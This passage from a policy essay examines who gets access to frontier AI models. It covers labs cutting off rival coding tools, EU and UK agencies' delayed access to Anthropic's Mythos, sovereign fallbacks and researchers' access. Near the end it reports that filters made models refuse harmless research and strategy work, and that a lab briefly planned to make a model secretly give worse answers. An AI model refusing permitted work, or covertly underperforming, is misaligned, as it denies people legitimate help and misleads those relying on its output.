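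Musk's admission under oath was better evidence than most laboratories could offer. OpenAI also immediately withheld Astra, its most dangerous model. But it chose to keep supplying its existing models for another 11 weeks, and developers with their own keys could have continued using them after that. If OpenAI thought SpaceX would misuse outputs that passed through Cursor, those arrangements left part of the risk in place. Cutting off Cursor would also have helped Codex. The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument".

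The December agreement doesn't settle the question. OpenAI credits technical progress by both companies, so it may have found a way to reduce a real risk. It may also have used the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind, and repeats TechCrunch's guess that it wanted more revenue before listing its shares. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the new protections would have satisfied a reasonable supplier in August.

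### A duty with an exception for safety

A compromise would let a laboratory refuse to supply a competitor on safety grounds if it followed criteria it had already published, applied them to its own products, and let the competitor appeal.

The laboratory would have to publish in advance the criteria that justify a refusal, such as a proven breach of its terms by the customer or its owner within the past three years. OpenAI's evidence about xAI might well have met that criterion. A reported takeover by a competitor would not have met it, so Anthropic could not have presented its decision on Windsurf as a safety measure. Vague criteria such as "trust" would defeat the purpose. The laboratory could leave out of the published version any details that would be useful to attackers, and disclose those details to the appeal body instead.

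The same test should apply to the laboratory's own products. If Anthropic decided that a model was too dangerous for other companies' coding tools, it could not put the same model in Claude Code with weaker protection. It could use the model in Claude Code with certain filters, records and account checks, but would then have to supply a competitor that provided equivalent ones. A laboratory might still write criteria that only it could satisfy, such as a requirement that the product run entirely on the laboratory's own servers. The appeal body should therefore ask whether a less restrictive measure would give similar protection.

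This condition also has a loophole, because a laboratory could keep the model out of its coding product but use it internally to write and improve that product. The laboratory would technically comply, but competitors would face the same disadvantage. Closing the loophole would mean regulating internal research, which would cost more and could force a laboratory to share a model before it had finished testing it.

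A court would take too long to decide an appeal against a refusal to supply, but a specialist body could do so within, say, 30 days, with experts who could examine confidential evidence from both sides. It would need the power to order supply on conditions, such as extra monitoring or a ban on storing outputs for training, because conditional access will resolve many disputes better than full access or none.

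The hardest question is what the customer receives during those 30 days. A dishonest customer may collect millions of outputs from a new model before the laboratory wins the appeal, but an honest customer that is cut off from every model may lose its business before it wins. The laboratory could keep supplying the models the customer already has and withhold new ones until the decision, which is close to what OpenAI did with Cursor. If it finds an attack in progress, it should be able to suspend the older models too, but it would have to give the appeal body its evidence within a day or two.

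The compromise would cost more to run than current law, and small laboratories would struggle with it. While customers can choose among several good models, a government could start with a lighter rule requiring a minimum notice period and written reasons before any laboratory cuts off an existing business customer. Windsurf would have had time to find other capacity, and the 11 weeks OpenAI gave Cursor would probably have been enough to comply. The full duty could apply only to a laboratory whose model had no close substitute, and a regulator would check every few months whether that was still true.

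## What happens to countries and researchers without access?

A company in Paris can buy Claude Fable 5.2, just as one in Chicago can. The main thing countries outside the United States lack is dependable access to the least restricted models. Independent researchers have a different problem, because the public models often block or limit the work they want to do.

### Who got in from abroad

Glasswing began as a largely American programme. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic chose 12 US technology companies as its main partners and admitted about 40 other organisations it did not name. Politico asked officials at eight European national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, although Britain's AISI already had.

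The June expansion reached more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no countries in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Anthropic said it intended to extend access much further.

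When the US export directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline ten days later, foreign customers could still use the company's other models, such as Opus 4.8. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers also kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The two testers that confirmed this, Dragos and Cisco, are American.

Foreign organisations fell further behind when access returned, because US institutions got Mythos 5 back first and foreign ones were still waiting after Commerce lifted the controls. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* objects that the directive sorted people by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. The directive covered a French engineer defending a power grid but not an American cybercriminal. A government worried about foreign spies has some reason to consider users' nationality, but the US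 government could still have exempted known defenders in allied countries, as it did the American institutions.

### The EU agency that waited three months

The European Commission asked for access to Mythos for weeks in the spring without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI did give the Commission access to its new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

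At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer but said the two sides were still working out the conditions. One open question, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. Any hosted model raises this problem, because an agency that uses one to search government software for flaws has to send the code to the host, in this case an American company, which could then also see the flaws.

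The directive arrived before there was an agreement and before ENISA had started using Mythos. The agency therefore lost the prospect of access, although Constantin describes it as cut off. The Commission then raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. Anthropic had delayed ENISA's access for more than three months but had not finally refused it, and the model was already out of date by the time ENISA could start testing.

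According to *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (Sfrijan, 2026), Regnier said ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra. Europe therefore lost less from the delay, although a second model might have found flaws that OpenAI's missed.

Regnier had earlier said the Commission would ensure it got Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. He later credited "constructive engagement" for the result, and there is no public sign that the Commission used those powers. They would have been poorly suited to the purpose anyway, because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model's risks, which is different from letting ENISA use the model to protect European software.

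ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that in the same month Anthropic left Britain's AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, while giving similar American organisations access. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the Financial Times. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later in September, however, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute.

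That loss would affect other countries too. AISI publishes many of its results, including the best public measurements of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and agencies that never get access to a model can use these results to decide how urgently to prepare.

### Will outsiders always come last?

Leicht predicted in the spring that new models would be released in stages. US national security agencies would see a model first, and might delay it or use it themselves. Trusted defenders, mostly American, would come next, followed by companies that passed strict checks. Everyone else would get a limited product, and would get the full model only after its successor had entered the same process. Leicht also expected Washington to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

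Leicht's prediction has largely held for restricted hacking models. It has been less accurate for general-purpose models, because Anthropic and OpenAI put their November flagships on general sale. But the June shutdown showed that foreign customers can lose such a model overnight, so the countries Leicht has in mind still have reason to prepare.

His simplest remedy is to build more data centres. This would help if a shortage of chips were keeping customers out, because more capacity means lower prices and looser limits on use. It would have done little for ENISA, which needed permission and agreed security terms, because one agency's tests use only a tiny share of a large developer's computing capacity.

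#### Electricity in return for access

Leicht's more ambitious idea is a bargain between allied governments and the companies that build data centres. The country offers cheap or guaranteed electricity, and in return the company promises that the country will always have access to frontier models. The data centre serves as security, because the country would cut off its power if the company broke the promise.

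Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre abroad, including $6 billion on chips that it could move to another country. If it broke its promise for an extra $1 billion in profit, it would lose closer to $4 billion, plus the income it missed during the move. Losing the whole investment would be a stronger deterrent.

This could deter a company from favouring its American customers for commercial reasons. It works less well against a US government order, which the company has to obey regardless of its contract. Leicht expects American technology companies with money at stake to lobby against such orders. The June episode casts some doubt on this. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials to the jailbreak that led to the directive, even though Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and so had a financial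 reason to want the models kept available.

The threat could also fail because carrying it out would hurt the host country, whose own hospitals and businesses may depend on the data centre. A smaller penalty would be more believable, such as a forfeited deposit or a higher electricity price for each month the company withholds a model.

The contract would also have to bind the company that controls access to the model. If Amazon owns the building and Anthropic withholds the model, cutting the power mainly punishes Amazon. A promise of "frontier capabilities" is too vague, because Anthropic could claim to have kept it by supplying Fable, or by supplying Mythos 5 after launching Mythos 5.1. The contract should specify the level of safeguards and the longest permitted delay after American customers get each new version.

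Countries with plenty of electricity and secure data centres could negotiate such terms. A poor country with an unreliable grid would have little to offer and would probably need to bargain as part of a regional group.

#### A national fallback

Leicht does not think middle powers can build their own frontier models today, but he wants them to keep some ability to build in case everything else fails. Several governments are trying to go further. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* mentions new EU plans for home-grown AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a British industry group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK and wants to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

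A useful fallback could be much more modest than a national model. A government could store a good open-weight model, reserve computers to run it and employ people who know how to adapt it. Public services would then practise switching to it, as hospitals practise using backup generators. The public was without Fable for less than three weeks, so a fallback that was already running would have covered the gap, whereas a national model that still needed a year of training would have come too late.

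The fallback would probably be several months behind the best closed models at hacking, and the country would still have to import the chips. It would keep ordinary services going but would be a poor substitute for a restricted model during a sophisticated attack.

### Access as a national security question

The RUSI article calls this "securitisation", a term from security studies for when governments present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, and a small group then makes the decisions with less public debate. RUSI's main example is the classified threshold in the June order. The EU can also demand access to a model, but under published powers and procedures.

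RUSI accepts that powerful models deserve some attention from security agencies. It objects to a small group deciding who may use them by criteria that outsiders cannot see. It also warns that a laboratory negotiating alone has little power to refuse its government, especially if it wants defence contracts. An industry-wide standard would make refusing easier. Publishing the criteria would also show an excluded ally whether it had failed a security requirement or had been refused only because it was foreign.

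RUSI thinks exclusion will probably lead more countries to rely on open-weight models. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. A government can also adapt it to local languages and run it on its own computers, which avoids ENISA's problem of sending sensitive code abroad. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

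Good tools and skilled staff can partly make up for a less capable model. RUSI points to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Defenders can do the same with a model that is a few months old.

Open-weight models still trail frontier models in the most difficult exploit work, according to RUSI, and attackers can download them too. A country that builds on Qwen also depends on Alibaba to publish the next version. US rules meant to keep American models away from Chinese intelligence services could give Chinese developers more influence in countries that would otherwise have bought American models.

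### Studying a model and using it

Some independent researchers need access to a frontier model to study the model itself, for example to find out whether it deceives its users. Others need it as a tool, perhaps to write code for an experiment on a different model. Both kinds of work can make AI safer, but they require different kinds of access.

People who study a model may need a version without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune it or access to its internal calculations, while people who use it for other work mainly need a strong model, a high usage limit and filters that don't block ordinary tasks.

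| What the researcher lacks | Effect on studying the model | Effect on using it |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model | Nobody outside can check it while the company uses it internally | The researcher works with a weaker tool than the company's staff |
| Prompt access to a new model | Problems may come to light after launch | Work starts weeks or months late |
| A version without filters | Tests measure the filters along with the model | Filters may block harmless tasks |
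| Enough computing power | Fewer tests, so rare failures are easier to miss | Fewer or smaller experiments |
| Fine-tuning and internal data | Hidden abilities are harder to find | Usually a smaller loss |

A delay in access matters more as AI speeds up research. In one projection based on the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress, the best models make software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while models three months older make it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 times and 9 times. These numbers are speculative, and the gap would be smaller in fields such as policy, where AI helps less.

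#### Which programmes exist, and whom they miss

Security researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak, and biologists can apply to Anthropic's life sciences programme. In the summer of 2026, neither company was known to offer a similar programme for people whose AI research triggered the filters. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners for the importance of their software, so excellent security alone would not have qualified a safety group. Anthropic named "safety testers" among its priorities for later expansions.

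Companies invite evaluators to test models before release. METR has said that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Apollo Research, another evaluator, reportedly did not have access to a version of Fable without the filters on AI research. Evaluators can't reliably measure how well a model does AI research if filters interrupt the work.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks companies to give evaluators adequate access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. RUSI complains that nobody has defined "appropriate". It adds that laboratories hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because the office also regulates them.

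These limits have disrupted good research, but researchers' accounts don't show how often, so it is hard to say how much work has been prevented. Over the summer, some safety researchers reported that filters on hacking had seriously disrupted their work on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Researchers in this field often have a model attempt sabotage, so their experiments can look like attacks. Others said Fable refused to help with small, harmless models or even with strategy documents. One stopped using Fable for technical work because they feared it might secretly give worse answers, which Anthropic had briefly planned for some AI research. But another used about two million tokens working on several small models without being blocked.

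Companies have reason to be careful about outside access, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and a view of its internal calculations could reveal trade secrets. But they also need to protect their models from their own employees, and the same protections would make outside access safer. If a company already trusts 1,000 employees with a model, adding 200 vetted researchers under the same controls should increase the risk only modestly.

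### A right to apply, a quota or a public intermediary?

A published right to apply would require a lab to state its criteria, decide by a deadline and explain any refusal. With a 30-day deadline, ENISA would have had an answer by the end of June. The US Commerce Department lifted its controls at about that time, but ENISA waited another ten weeks. Under such a right, Anthropic would have had to say whether the remaining obstacle was security, the contract or the US government. The right could not override an export ban, but a foreign applicant would know whom to negotiate with.

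Researchers would gain even more from such a right, because many have no suitable programme to apply to. A laboratory could add a research category to its existing application form, ask about the experiment's purpose and security arrangements, and lift only the filters that block the experiment.

A laboratory that had to reserve 10% of 200 places for foreign organisations could easily evade the purpose of the quota by filling all 20 with large companies in a few rich countries. Reserving places for public agencies would be better, though any number would still be arbitrary. For researchers, a quota of computing power makes more sense than a quota of places. A laboratory might set aside 1% of a restricted model's capacity for outside safety research. An independent panel should allocate this capacity, because otherwise the laboratory could give most of it to researchers who were unlikely to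 criticise it.

ENISA could also act as a public intermediary, for example by scanning software for small utilities across Europe. But everyone who relied on it would lose access at once if the laboratory or the US government cut it off. Countries would be safer with two intermediaries that used models from different companies.

For researchers, the intermediary could be a secure public laboratory where vetted people log in to study a model without taking a copy. It should have no power to fine the developer, since that power makes companies wary of the AI Office. It would also need the right to publish its findings and to disclose which requests for access were denied. Otherwise, researchers who depended on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model would have good reason to keep quiet about problems with the current one.
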